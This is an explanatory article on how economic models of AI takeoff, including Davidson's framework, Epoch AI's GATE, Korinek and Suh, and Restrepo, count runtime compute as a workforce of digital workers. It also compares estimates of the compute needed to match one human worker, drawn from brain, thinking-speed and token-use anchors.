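# Runtime compute as labour in models of AI takeoff

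## What runtime compute is and why takeoff models count it

Runtime compute, which engineers usually call inference compute, is the computing power that a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model uses while it works, for example to answer a question or write a program. Economists and forecasters who study AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it, treat runtime compute as a form of labour. They estimate how much of it is needed to do one person's work, then divide the total supply by that amount to get a number of workers. Both quantities are hard to estimate, and it is also hard to determine what the resulting workforce can do.

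Compute is measured in two units that look alike. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a piece of work is measured in FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second.

### Takeoff and the list of tasks

Modellers define the start and end of takeoff differently. In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from a system that can replace an AI developer's whole coding staff and runs to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether takeoff happens at all, meaning whether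 AI's contribution to AI research can keep progress accelerating if the number of chips and of human researchers stays fixed.

To measure what share of the work AI does, modellers usually describe the economy, or a research laboratory, as a set of tasks, pieces of work that either a person or a machine might do. A job combines several tasks. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, give the example of a taxi driver, who drives the car, makes commitments to passengers and collects fees; a self-driving car takes over only the driving. Davidson counts part of a workflow as cognitive if someone could in principle do it remotely or if the human brain does it, so some of a plumber's work qualifies. Each task gets a weight equal to its economic value in 2020. World output is about $100 trillion a year and labour receives about half, so 20% of the work is worth about $10 trillion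 a year. A fixed set of tasks is a simplification, since new tasks keep appearing.

Davidson's milestone requires AI capable enough to do the tasks and enough computing power to run copies that could replace every human now doing them. A single machine that could do any lawyer's work would meet the capability requirement for law but would leave nearly every lawyer employed. This is why takeoff models track runtime compute.

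"Readily" also means that organisations would find the switch profitable and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. The milestone therefore describes what AI could do, and actual use may lag well behind. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a companion post to the report, Davidson guessed that capability would take about three years to go from 20% to 100%, and that, if AI does what people intend, deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks.

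### Training once, running many times

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, until its performance improves. Training compute is the total computation this takes. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes training from running by their costs. Training is a fixed cost, and its product is non-rival, meaning that using one copy of the weights doesn't prevent the use of another. The developer can therefore install the weights on any number of machines without training again. Running the model is a recurring cost because every copy occupies chips and draws power for as long as it works.

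Roughly, training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and runtime compute determines how much of them gets done. Economists call these the extensive and intensive margins of automation. The distinction is inexact because developers keep training models after release, and because runtime compute also adds some capability, within limits. A model can solve harder problems if it runs for longer, for example by generating many candidate solutions and picking the best.

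Better algorithms let the same chips do more. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Figures for effective compute are directly comparable only if they share a base year and a unit. Tadepalli uses "effective compute" for compute already converted into researcher-equivalents, which is closer to a headcount than to a number of operations.

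### Labour that investment can buy

Growth theorists call an input to production an accumulable factor if its quantity rises when people invest output in it. Machines are accumulable, but human labour is not, because a country cannot double its adult population in a year by investing its savings.

A standard production function shows how much hangs on this. Write output as

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

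where L is labour, K is capital and A is the level of technology; the exponents are those of Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. Hold labour fixed and multiply the machines by ten. Output rises by a factor of 10^0.3, which is almost exactly two. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are no extra people to work with it. Now let L include AI workers that run on chips, and multiply labour and capital by ten together. Output rises tenfold, the economy has ten times as much to invest, and the round can start again.

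Research can make the loop stronger. If part of output pays for research, and research raises A, then ten times the inputs eventually yield more than ten times the output, and growth speeds up. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate when this would still hold if some inputs were fixed. Suppose that, at a given level of technology, output varies as the accumulable inputs raised to some power β. A value below one would mean that something investment can't multiply, such as land, limits production. US estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find imply that research adds about 0.32 to the exponent. Growth would then accelerate for any β above 0.68, even if fixed inputs held production back a fair amount, though applying estimates from US history to an economy full of AI workers is a large extrapolation.

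Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* points out that firms can double the number of AI chips each year, while the human population cannot grow that fast. OpenAI's spending on compute rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call artificial labour "labour-like in production but capital-like in accumulation", which fairly describes what takeoff models assume.

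### From machines to compute

Economists were modelling machines that take over tasks well before they had AI in mind. Nakamura and Zeira trace the idea to a 1961 paper by Champernowne. *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) built it into a theory of growth to explain why labour-saving technology spreads only in countries with high productivity. In this theory, a producer buys a machine only where wages make workers more expensive than the machine. The same test applies to an AI model, with the cost of running it replacing the machine's price.

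Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, counted machines directly as labour. The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, writes labour as L = H + U, humans plus machines intelligent enough to replace them, and assumes investors can buy U at the price of computers. In its main example, that price halves every two years, the human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1% a year. The economy then grows by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence is worth buying and by 45% a year afterwards. If jobs that only humans can do keep a fifth of labour's weight, the economy's doubling time rises from 18 months to 27. Hanson meant the parameters to be conservative, but also assumed that machines are ready as soon as someone pays for them and never wear out, both of which raise the growth estimate.

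*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, sets out a version of the task model that later work on AI has borrowed. One unit of labour produces one unit of a task until the task is automated, after which one unit of capital produces it. A unit of capital is defined as whatever does one unit of a task, so capital has no physical unit. The tasks are also weak links, meaning that output depends heavily on whichever ones are in short supply.

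With compute in capital's place, the unit becomes something an engineer could measure. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, writes the quantity of any given kind of work as

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour on it, Q is the compute that the economy assigns to it, and α is the compute that reproduces one unit of human work. If nobody knows how to make computers do the work, α is infinite and compute adds nothing. Tadepalli makes the same substitution for the tasks of AI research.

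AI forecasters, meanwhile, had been counting operations without modelling the economy. According to the AI Futures Project, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the number of operations per second that the human brain performs to predict when human-level AI would arrive. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, and by 1999 he had changed this to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" instead estimated the compute needed to train a system comparable to the brain, and allowed for better algorithms. Davidson's report and GATE combined the two traditions by having compute perform the tasks in economists' models.

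### The basic identity

Language models work in tokens, units of text about three quarters of an English word long, and for a given model each token takes a roughly predictable number of operations. Tokens therefore make a convenient bridge between chips and office work. A digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much work as one full-time human on tasks the AI can do. The number of them is

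**digital workers = usable runtime compute per day ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per human workday)**

The product in brackets is the runtime requirement, the compute needed to match one human's work for a day. It has the same role as α in Restrepo's equation.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company can devote 10^25 FLOP a day to running its model. The model needs 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token and uses 4 million tokens to do what a person does in a workday. A workday's worth of work therefore takes 2.5 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^6 = 10^18 FLOP. Dividing 10^25 by 10^18 gives 10^7, or 10 million digital workers.

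The 4 million tokens are not words that a person says or types. They are what the AI gets through in completing a day's worth of human tasks, including its intermediate reasoning and its dead ends. Nor are 10 million workers the same as 10 million running sessions. A session that produces 100 tokens a second around the clock gets through 8.6 million tokens, a little over two human workdays in this example. (Chips also work weekends. Setting 365 days against roughly 230 human working days would raise the count by more than half, so it pays to check whether an estimate is per day or per year.)

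A modeller first has to choose an equation for how the AI workers combine with people and with each other. In the denominator, FLOP per token depends on the model's size, and tokens per workday depends on how efficiently the model works through a problem. Both can change when developers train larger models or trade training compute against runtime compute. The numerator starts from a count of chips and their advertised speed. The modeller has to discount the speed, because no chip reaches it in practice, and the total, because developers keep part of their compute for training and experiments. The numerator then rises from year to year as developers add new chips and falls as chips wear out or become outdated. The formula leaves out the cost of fitting AI into an organisation and supervising it, so the modeller has to account for that separately.

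Modellers who use effective compute can mistakenly count the same efficiency gain twice. Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient to run. The modeller can either halve the FLOP per token, or keep the old figure and double the numerator by measuring it in effective compute. Either method gives 20 million workers in the example. Doing both gives 40 million, an easy error to make when the two figures come from different papers.

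Ten million AI workers spread over the world economy would add well under one per cent to the workforce. But the leading AI laboratories have only about 10,000 employees between them, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, and not all of those are researchers. If the 10 million worked on AI research instead, they would outnumber the laboratories' employees by about a thousand to one, and much of the argument for a fast takeoff starts from that ratio.

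But the number of digital workers is a ratio of quantities, and more copies do not make up for missing ability. Tadepalli objects to growth models that treat all research effort as one pool, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Counting digital workers raises the same problem. Ten million of them may be very useful on tasks the AI can do, but if no amount of compute would let it do a task, the runtime requirement for that task is infinite and the number of digital workers is zero.

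## How models turn runtime compute into work on tasks

Four models of AI's economic effects convert runtime compute into work with nearly the same equation:

work on task i = L_i + C_i / R_i

L_i is the number of people doing the task, C_i is the runtime compute allocated to it and R_i is its runtime requirement, so C_i / R_i is the number of digital workers. The models differ on whether R_i is higher for harder tasks, how the economy chooses C_i, and where better software enters the calculation. With one model's default settings, the same chips amount to ten trillion workers on the easiest task and ten thousand on the hardest.

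### Four versions of one equation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, makes the number of AIs proportional to spending on running them, the compute that each dollar buys and the quality of the software. Dividing by the runtime requirement gives a count:

N = S × H × E / R

N is the number of AIs, S is software quality, H is the computing speed a dollar buys, E is spending on running AIs and R is the runtime requirement. The default R is 10^16 FLOP/s with 2020 algorithms. This is the requirement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can readily do practically every cognitive task, so an easy task may need far less.

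Davidson uses this compute in a simulation of the world economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute at a given level of automation. Davidson mostly assumes how compute is divided between them. For instance, once investors "wake up" to AI's potential, the share of the world's compute that runs AIs on software research climbs quickly to about 20%. By default, investors wake up when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, though Davidson calls the investment assumptions "hacky".

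*GATE* has a separate requirement for each task. It lines tasks up from i = 0, the easiest, to i = 1, the hardest, and computes

N_i = C_i / R_i, with R_i = 10^(γ₀ + γ₁ × i)

where γ₀ fixes the requirement of the easiest task and γ₁ is the number of tenfold steps from there to the hardest. (A model with too little training for a task pays a runtime penalty on top.) The defaults are γ₀ = 15 and γ₁ = 9, so one worker's worth of the easiest task takes 10^15 FLOP a year and of the hardest 10^24. Each further tenth of the task list costs about eight times as much to run as the tenth before it.

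The low end comes from optical character recognition, one of the first tasks computers took over. At about a million operations per character and 20 characters a second, a year of reading takes roughly 6 × 10^14 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds up. The high end starts from an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, and adds one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is efficient. Both figures are for a machine that runs around the clock, though the employee it replaces works about a quarter of those hours.

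GATE starts in 2025 with 10^28 effective FLOP a year for running AI. Dividing that by the two requirements gives the ten trillion and the ten thousand workers above. But within the ranges GATE allows for γ₀ and γ₁, the hardest task could need anything from 10^20 to 10^28 FLOP a year. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the model's quantitative predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative dynamics.

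Converted from FLOP per year to FLOP per second, GATE's hardest task needs about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, three times Davidson's figure of 10^16 for AGI. But Davidson's figure is based on 2020 software, while GATE's is based on 2025 software. If software quality doubled every two and a half years, as Davidson conservatively assumes, Davidson's figure falls to 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and GATE's hardest task needs about 13 times as much. About 88% of GATE's tasks would still need less than Davidson's adjusted figure.

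In GATE, a hypothetical social planner splits compute between training AI and running it on each task to give households the best path of consumption over time. Training and running together cannot use more than the total effective compute, so better software raises the number of digital workers in the same proportion on every task.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, preferably measured as the number of operations a machine needs to carry the task out. Adding up a spreadsheet ranks low, and walking on two legs over uneven ground ranks high. An automation index I marks how far up this ranking machines have got. Work on a task of complexity i is

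y(i) = k(i) + l(i) if i is below I

y(i) = l(i) otherwise

where k(i) is the capital on the task, including compute, and l(i) is the labour. One unit of capital does one unit of work on every automated task. This sits oddly with the ranking, because a task that needs a million times as many operations costs no more to run once the index has passed it. Complexity delays automation in this model without making it more expensive. Korinek and Suh begin from a more general equation, y(i) = a_K(i) k(i) + a_L(i) l(i), in which a_K(i) and a_L(i) are the productivities of capital and labour. A modeller could put the missing cost back by setting a_K(i) to 1/R_i, but they set it to one for all automated tasks.

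Because all automated tasks are alike, firms divide capital evenly among them, at least while labour is scarce. Each task gets k = K / Φ(I), where K is total capital and Φ(I) is the share of tasks below the automation index I. The model has no separate term for software. Growth in I is exogenous and reflects improvements in both hardware and algorithms.

Restrepo allows any pattern of requirements across tasks. With task ω and time t written out, the equation from the previous section becomes

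X_t(ω) = L_t(ω) + Q_t(ω) / α_t(ω)

As before, X is work, L is labour and Q is physical compute, while α is the runtime requirement. The economy divides its compute among tasks to maximise output, and the amount used on all tasks cannot exceed the economy's total, Q_t. Software progress lowers α task by task, and takes it from infinity to a finite number when someone first works out how to automate the work. For physical jobs, Restrepo reinterprets Q as a bundle of compute and energy.

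GATE's treatment of software is a special case of Restrepo's in which α equals R_i / S, so every task's compute requirement falls by the same proportion as software improves. Restrepo's equation, unlike GATE's, can represent software that becomes twice as good at writing code but no better at reading contracts. The *GATE* paper lists as a limitation that the model reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension.

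| Model | What one unit of compute yields on an automated task | Runtime requirement across tasks | How compute reaches tasks | How software enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 1/R of an AGI, with R = 10^16 FLOP/s | Default figure is for AI that can do every cognitive task | Assumed shares for goods, hardware research and software research | Multiplies physical compute |
| *GATE* | 1/R_i of a worker | Rises a billionfold from easiest to hardest | Planner's best choice | Multiplies physical compute, equally for all tasks |
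| Korinek and Suh | One unit of work per unit of capital | Same for all | Evenly, while labour is scarce | Only through the automation index |
| Restrepo | 1/α(ω) units of work | Differs by task, in any pattern | Whatever maximises output | Lowers α, task by task |

### People and compute as perfect substitutes

These equations add people and compute together, which makes them perfect substitutes within a task. R_i units of compute replace one person, regardless of how many people have already been replaced. GATE, like Korinek and Suh, assumes that different tasks are complements, so a surplus of finished code does little to make up for a shortage of testing.

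Adding AI work to human work on a task requires three assumptions. The ten-millionth copy of a model must add as much as the first, without repeating what other copies have already done. Customers must be willing to trade the AI's output against a person's at a fixed rate. The AI's work must also need no human checking, and Restrepo assumes AI systems that run without human input or guidance. If a lawyer has to read every contract that an AI drafts, then drafting and review are two tasks, and the AI has automated only the drafting.

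Restrepo defends the assumption by arguing that enough compute can make up for any shortfall in quality. An AI therapist that never tires and is available at any hour might need an enormous α to compensate for the missing human touch, but α would still be finite. This argument is less convincing for work that has to happen in sequence, because running more copies in parallel doesn't speed up a series of steps that each depend on the last. GATE also leaves out these serial constraints.

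Davidson handles crowding at a later stage, with a penalty for doing research in parallel, so doubling the research effort less than doubles the speed of progress. In Davidson's analysis, this penalty has the third-largest effect on takeoff speed of any parameter, after the training requirement for AGI and the gap in training compute between 20% automation and full automation.

### Capable enough and cheap enough

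When people and compute are perfect substitutes, a firm chooses between them by comparing costs, as in Zeira's theory. If p is the hourly price of one unit of compute, an hour of a digital worker's time costs p × R_i, and the firm uses both people and compute only when this equals the hourly wage. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) uses the same rule in another growth model, where firms automate one task after another as machine costs fall.

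Price matters only once AI can do the task at all, hence the two conditions in Davidson's milestone, capability and enough runtime compute.

In GATE, the share of tasks AI can do depends on training compute. By default, that share starts at 10%. It begins to rise when training compute reaches about 10^30.5 effective FLOP and reaches 100% at 10^36.5, so each tenfold increase in between adds about 15 percentage points. The planner can use runtime compute only on tasks AI can already do. Epoch AI notes that the model assumes any task can eventually be automated, given enough compute and innovation. Korinek and Suh also consider an economy where task complexity has no upper limit and there is always some work AI can't do.

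To replace people at a task, AI needs enough runtime compute to match the whole volume of work they do. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses email as an example. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion similarly productive ones to replace them all. The amount required can also rise, because if people who used to write emails take up coding, AI must produce more code than before to replace the coders.

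Davidson argues that compute is already cheap. An A100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2020, rented for about $1 an hour and delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s. At a standard estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, ten A100s could run a brain's worth of computation for $10 an hour. But Davidson's own requirement of 10^16 FLOP/s would cost $100 an hour, more than most jobs pay. The argument therefore relies on compute getting cheaper, or software getting better, before AGI arrives. Davidson expects both, but cautions that heavy demand for chips could push prices back up and that AI may be very expensive to run when it first manages a valuable task. In either case, there would be a period when AI could do the work but people would still do it for less money.

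Davidson concludes that runtime compute is rarely a bottleneck to automation, largely because training AGI would take so much compute. Davidson's best guess is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. By the time the world could do a training run that large, it could, on some further assumptions, run about 10 trillion AGIs at 10^16 FLOP/s each. Together they would perform as many operations in about four months as the whole training run. Davidson acknowledges that if AGI took less than 10^28 FLOP to train, there might be too few copies to speed up AI research significantly.

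Korinek and Suh's model shows how a shortage could arise across a whole economy. People keep to the tasks that machines cannot do for as long as

K / L > Φ(I) / (1 − Φ(I))

where L is total labour. In words, each automated task must have more capital on it than each unautomated task has labour. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, the condition holds until machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, about 91%. If automation spreads further without more capital, some people go back to work that machines could do, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

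An extension of the model treats compute as equipment that firms build for particular tasks and cannot move to other tasks. If a batch of tasks suddenly becomes automatable, it has no compute at first, so people keep doing all of the work until chips accumulate. This probably overstates the delay for tasks that a single language model can do, since a chip used for answering email can be switched to debugging software.

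### Dividing a fixed stock of compute

Suppose a company has 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s of usable runtime compute and a model that can do two tasks. Answering customer email takes 10^14 FLOP/s per digital worker, and debugging software takes 10^15. The company could run 1.1 million digital workers on email or 110,000 on debugging. If it split the compute equally, it could run 550,000 on email and 55,000 on debugging. To run the same number on both, 100,000 each, it would have to give debugging ten-elevenths of the compute.

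The best division depends on how well more of one task makes up for less of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero if the tasks are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as they become more interchangeable. If the two tasks count equally in output and people have left both, the numbers of workers should satisfy

N_email / N_debugging = (R_debugging / R_email)^σ

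GATE's default σ works out to about 0.61. Debugging requires ten times as much compute per worker as email, so email gets about four times as many workers (10^0.61), but debugging still takes 71% of the compute.

Now the model learns to review contracts, a third task of equal weight, and the company buys no new chips. The numbers of digital workers depend on how much compute the new task takes:

| | Email | Debugging | Contracts |
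|---|---|---|---|
| Before contract review | 316,000 | 78,000 | 0 |
| Contract review at 10^14 FLOP/s per worker | 246,000 | 61,000 | 246,000 |
| Contract review at 10^15 FLOP/s per worker | 185,000 | 46,000 | 46,000 |

The older tasks lose 22% of their digital workers if contract review needs as little compute as email, and 42% if it needs as much as debugging. If all tasks had equal requirements, as Korinek and Suh assume, adding a third task would take a third of the capital from each of the first two, however hard the new task was. A model of that kind will understate how much a hard task reduces the number of digital workers available for other tasks.

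People may not stop reviewing contracts right away, though. If 200,000 people do it now, replacing them all at 10^15 FLOP/s each would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, nearly twice what the company has. The company therefore can't fully automate contract review, even though the model can do it. Replacing one reviewer takes compute that could run ten email workers, so the company should move compute to contracts only while a reviewer's work is worth more than the work of those ten.

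In a market, the price of compute brings about the same result. Automating one task can raise that price enough to temporarily reverse the automation of another. If 10^14 FLOP/s costs $1 an hour, a digital email worker costs $1 an hour and a digital debugger costs $10. If demand for contract review then raised the price of compute fivefold, these workers would cost $5 and $50, and a company that could hire human debuggers for $30 an hour would go back to them.

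### Wages and the compute that replaces them

The price comparison also limits wages, since no firm will pay a person more for an automatable task than the replacement compute would cost. Restrepo works out where this leads when AI can do all work and the stock of compute grows without limit. Let A be the output that one more unit of compute produces. Let CEU(s), the compute-equivalent units of skill s, be the highest α among the tasks that people with that skill can do. For people whose most compute-hungry work AI also does, the wage approaches

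W(s) = A × CEU(s)

A person who does one unit of task ω saves α(ω) units of compute, which can produce A × α(ω) of output elsewhere. People therefore earn most in the task that saves the most compute. Their wages stay above zero even though AI can do everything they do, because the compute has other uses.

Some work may stay entirely with people. Restrepo calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests crafts and hospitality as examples. People who do only this work earn less than A × CEU(s), since compute would replace them at any higher wage. Energy production and logistics are more likely to be bottlenecks, which must expand for growth to continue indefinitely. Compute eventually does at least part of every bottleneck task, because people alone could supply only a fixed amount while everything else expanded.

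Better software doesn't necessarily lower these wages. If every α halves, each unit of compute produces twice as much, so A doubles and A × CEU(s) stays the same. If α halves only for contract review, A hardly changes and reviewers' wages fall by nearly half, unless their skills let them move to other work that takes more compute.

Labour's share of income still tends to zero in Restrepo's model, because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not, but this could take a long time. Restrepo puts the economy's present computing capacity at 10^21 FLOP/s and a human brain's at between 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP/s. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain performs, replacing eight billion people would take between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 FLOP/s, or 80,000 to 8 million times present capacity. Compute would match people sooner if AI needs less of it than a brain does, and on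 GATE's default settings about 94% of tasks need less than even the lower brain estimate.

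## Estimating the compute that matches one human worker

Modellers estimate the runtime requirement from one of three anchors: how much computation the human brain performs, how fast people think, or how many tokens AI models use on tasks that people have also done. Depending on the anchor, estimates of how many digital workers OpenAI's 2025 computing capacity could run range from about 100,000 to 80 million.

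### The brain's computation

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated what computing speed would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and that there is under a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

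The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or connections between nerve cells, and each cell fires 0.1 to 1 times per second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals across synapses per second. If modelling each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within that range and other kinds of signalling to add little.

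Other methods give less certain answers. Scaling up from image-recognition software to the whole brain yields 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, while scaling up from detailed models of the retina yields as much as 10^20. A third approach uses the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. Erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy, so even an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do only about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This isn't a strict ceiling, because the brain may not compute in steps that resemble FLOP.

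Carlsmith's figure is an amount of compute that would probably suffice, and the minimum might be lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks would be enough to replace a steel bridge, when a better design might use far fewer. An AI model with worse software than the brain's can also need much more compute than the brain does, or fail with any amount. The brain anchor is therefore weak evidence about what any particular model needs.

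As with GATE's figures, the compute required also depends on how many hours are counted. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a full day takes 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, while an eight-hour workday takes 2.9 × 10^19.

### Human thinking speed

The second anchor treats thought as a stream of words. Epoch AI takes people to think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post that estimates how many copies of a human-level AI could run at once, collects several alternatives. Over an eight-hour day they work out as follows:

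| Human speed | Tokens per second | Tokens in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, 52 words a minute | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| Inner monologue, as estimated by the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner | 1.7 | 48,000 |
| Reading, 238 words a minute | 5.3 | 152,000 |
| Thinking, 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 8.4 | 243,000 |
| Writing, thinking and speaking together, 10 words a second (Davidson) | 13.3 | 384,000 |

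Davidson used 10 words a second as a deliberate overestimate of the speed of human thought. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, treats that number as the ordinary speed.

This anchor assumes that a token from an AI model accomplishes as much as a token's worth of human thought, which is a bigger problem than the twelvefold range in the table. *Counting AGIs* proposes a correction factor called capabilities per token. If a model's tokens are a thousandth as useful as a person's, the model needs a thousand times as many. (The post's formula multiplies the compute per AI by this factor where it should divide, so a less capable model would come out as a larger workforce.) A model's tokens can also accomplish more than the anchor assumes. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in autumn 2025, translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's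 thinking time would suggest.

### Tokens used on timed tasks

The third anchor counts the tokens a model uses to complete real tasks, which avoids guessing what a token is worth. The usual measure is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation. METR times people on tasks such as debugging a program, then gives the same tasks to AI agents, models that work through many steps and use tools such as a code editor. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. Multiplying by eight gives 800,000 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour workday.

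Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At that rate, a workday's worth of these tasks would take between 8 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^18 FLOP. That is 6 to 360 times less than a brain would use in eight hours at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate. GPT-5 therefore seems to have needed less compute than that estimate implies for the brain, on the software tasks it can do.

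But METR cautions that its human times are closer to those of a new hire or an outside contractor than to those of an experienced employee. Suppose a newcomer needs an hour for a repair that someone familiar with the program could make in 15 minutes. An agent that makes the repair with 500,000 tokens has done only 15 minutes of the experienced person's work, so matching that person takes four times as much compute as matching the newcomer. METR's tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clearer instructions and success criteria than most jobs.

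### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025 Epoch AI combined the thinking-speed and task anchors to estimate how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy. To do this, it estimated in two ways how many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day.

The first approach started from chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and devoted 44% of it, or 480,000 H100s, to running models. Allowing for chips running well below their theoretical speed, this came to about 10^25 FLOP a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second approach started from usage. ChatGPT handled perhaps 4 billion messages a day at an average of 4,000 tokens each, and outside developers added about a quarter as much, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Mixing the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. For comparison,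 Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day.

Dividing this supply by each anchor gives very different workforces:

| Anchor | Requirement per workday | Digital workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 tokens | 24 million |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million |
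| Brain, running eight hours | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 |
| Brain, running all day | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 120,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million digital workers, which implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per workday. Its 90% interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million workers, a 750-fold range, so the median is only a rough estimate.

Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million is 70 times the all-day brain figure, which it rounds to 100,000, but it describes the gap as around 500 times. The 500 may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation, since the study's abstract, as Epoch AI published it, mentions "tens of millions" of digital workers, and 50 million would be 500 times the brain figure. If the brain runs for only eight hours a day, the gap shrinks to about 20 times.

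A cruder method uses prices. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed calculated from METR's data that $80 of AI use replaced about 13 hours of human labour. That is about $6 per hour of labour, half the hourly rental price of an H100, so half an hour on an H100 replaced an hour of expert work. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100s would supply about 2.9 million eight-hour workdays every day, which is within the range that Epoch AI got from METR's tasks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations rely on METR's tasks and the price method assumes that customers pay exactly what tokens cost to produce.

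### Newer measurements

Developers now use agents for work that takes people hours, which gives better data. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* (2026) originally assumed 140 million tokens per eight-hour workday. It later cut the figure to about 10 million, based on one research firm's records of its analysts' work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The firm spent roughly $7 to $30 on tokens for a day's worth of work such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. That is around $1 to $4 per hour of human work, or 7 to 30 million tokens per day at about $1 per million tokens. The post keeps a range of under a million to about 100 million tokens because the first work that firms hand to AI may be unusually easy for it.

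The ten million figure may not be comparable with the 2.7 million tokens implied by Epoch AI's median, because the two may differ in whether they include input tokens. An agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps each time it acts, so it takes in far more text than it writes. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, caseymilkweed reports that agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an average eight-hour run. The requirement for such a run is therefore about half a million tokens if only output is counted, and nearly 30 million if input is included.

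Caching also reduces the compute needed for input, because a provider can store the results of processing a passage and reuse them at the next step. Multiplying all 30 million tokens by the FLOP needed to process an uncached token would therefore overstate the compute. The estimated workforce will be far too small if the supply counts only the tokens that models write but the requirement per worker also includes the tokens they read.

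The RE-Bench runs cost about $123 each, against $1,855 for a human expert. The $123 paid for eight hours of an agent's time, which is not necessarily equivalent to eight hours of expert work, because agents did better than people on small time budgets but worse on large ones.

Requirements also depend heavily on the model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran several of them on 220 professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark whose tasks take experts about seven hours on average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 58 million tokens on the whole set, Opus 4.6 used 160 million and Sonnet 4.6 used 280 million, or roughly 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 million tokens per eight hours of expert time. Sonnet 4.6's work was also rated much higher than Sonnet 4.5's, so some of the extra tokens went towards better work.

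Newer models don't always need more turns to complete a task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5. But a stronger model may cost more per token, so the research firm SemiAnalysis prefers to compare models by cost per task.

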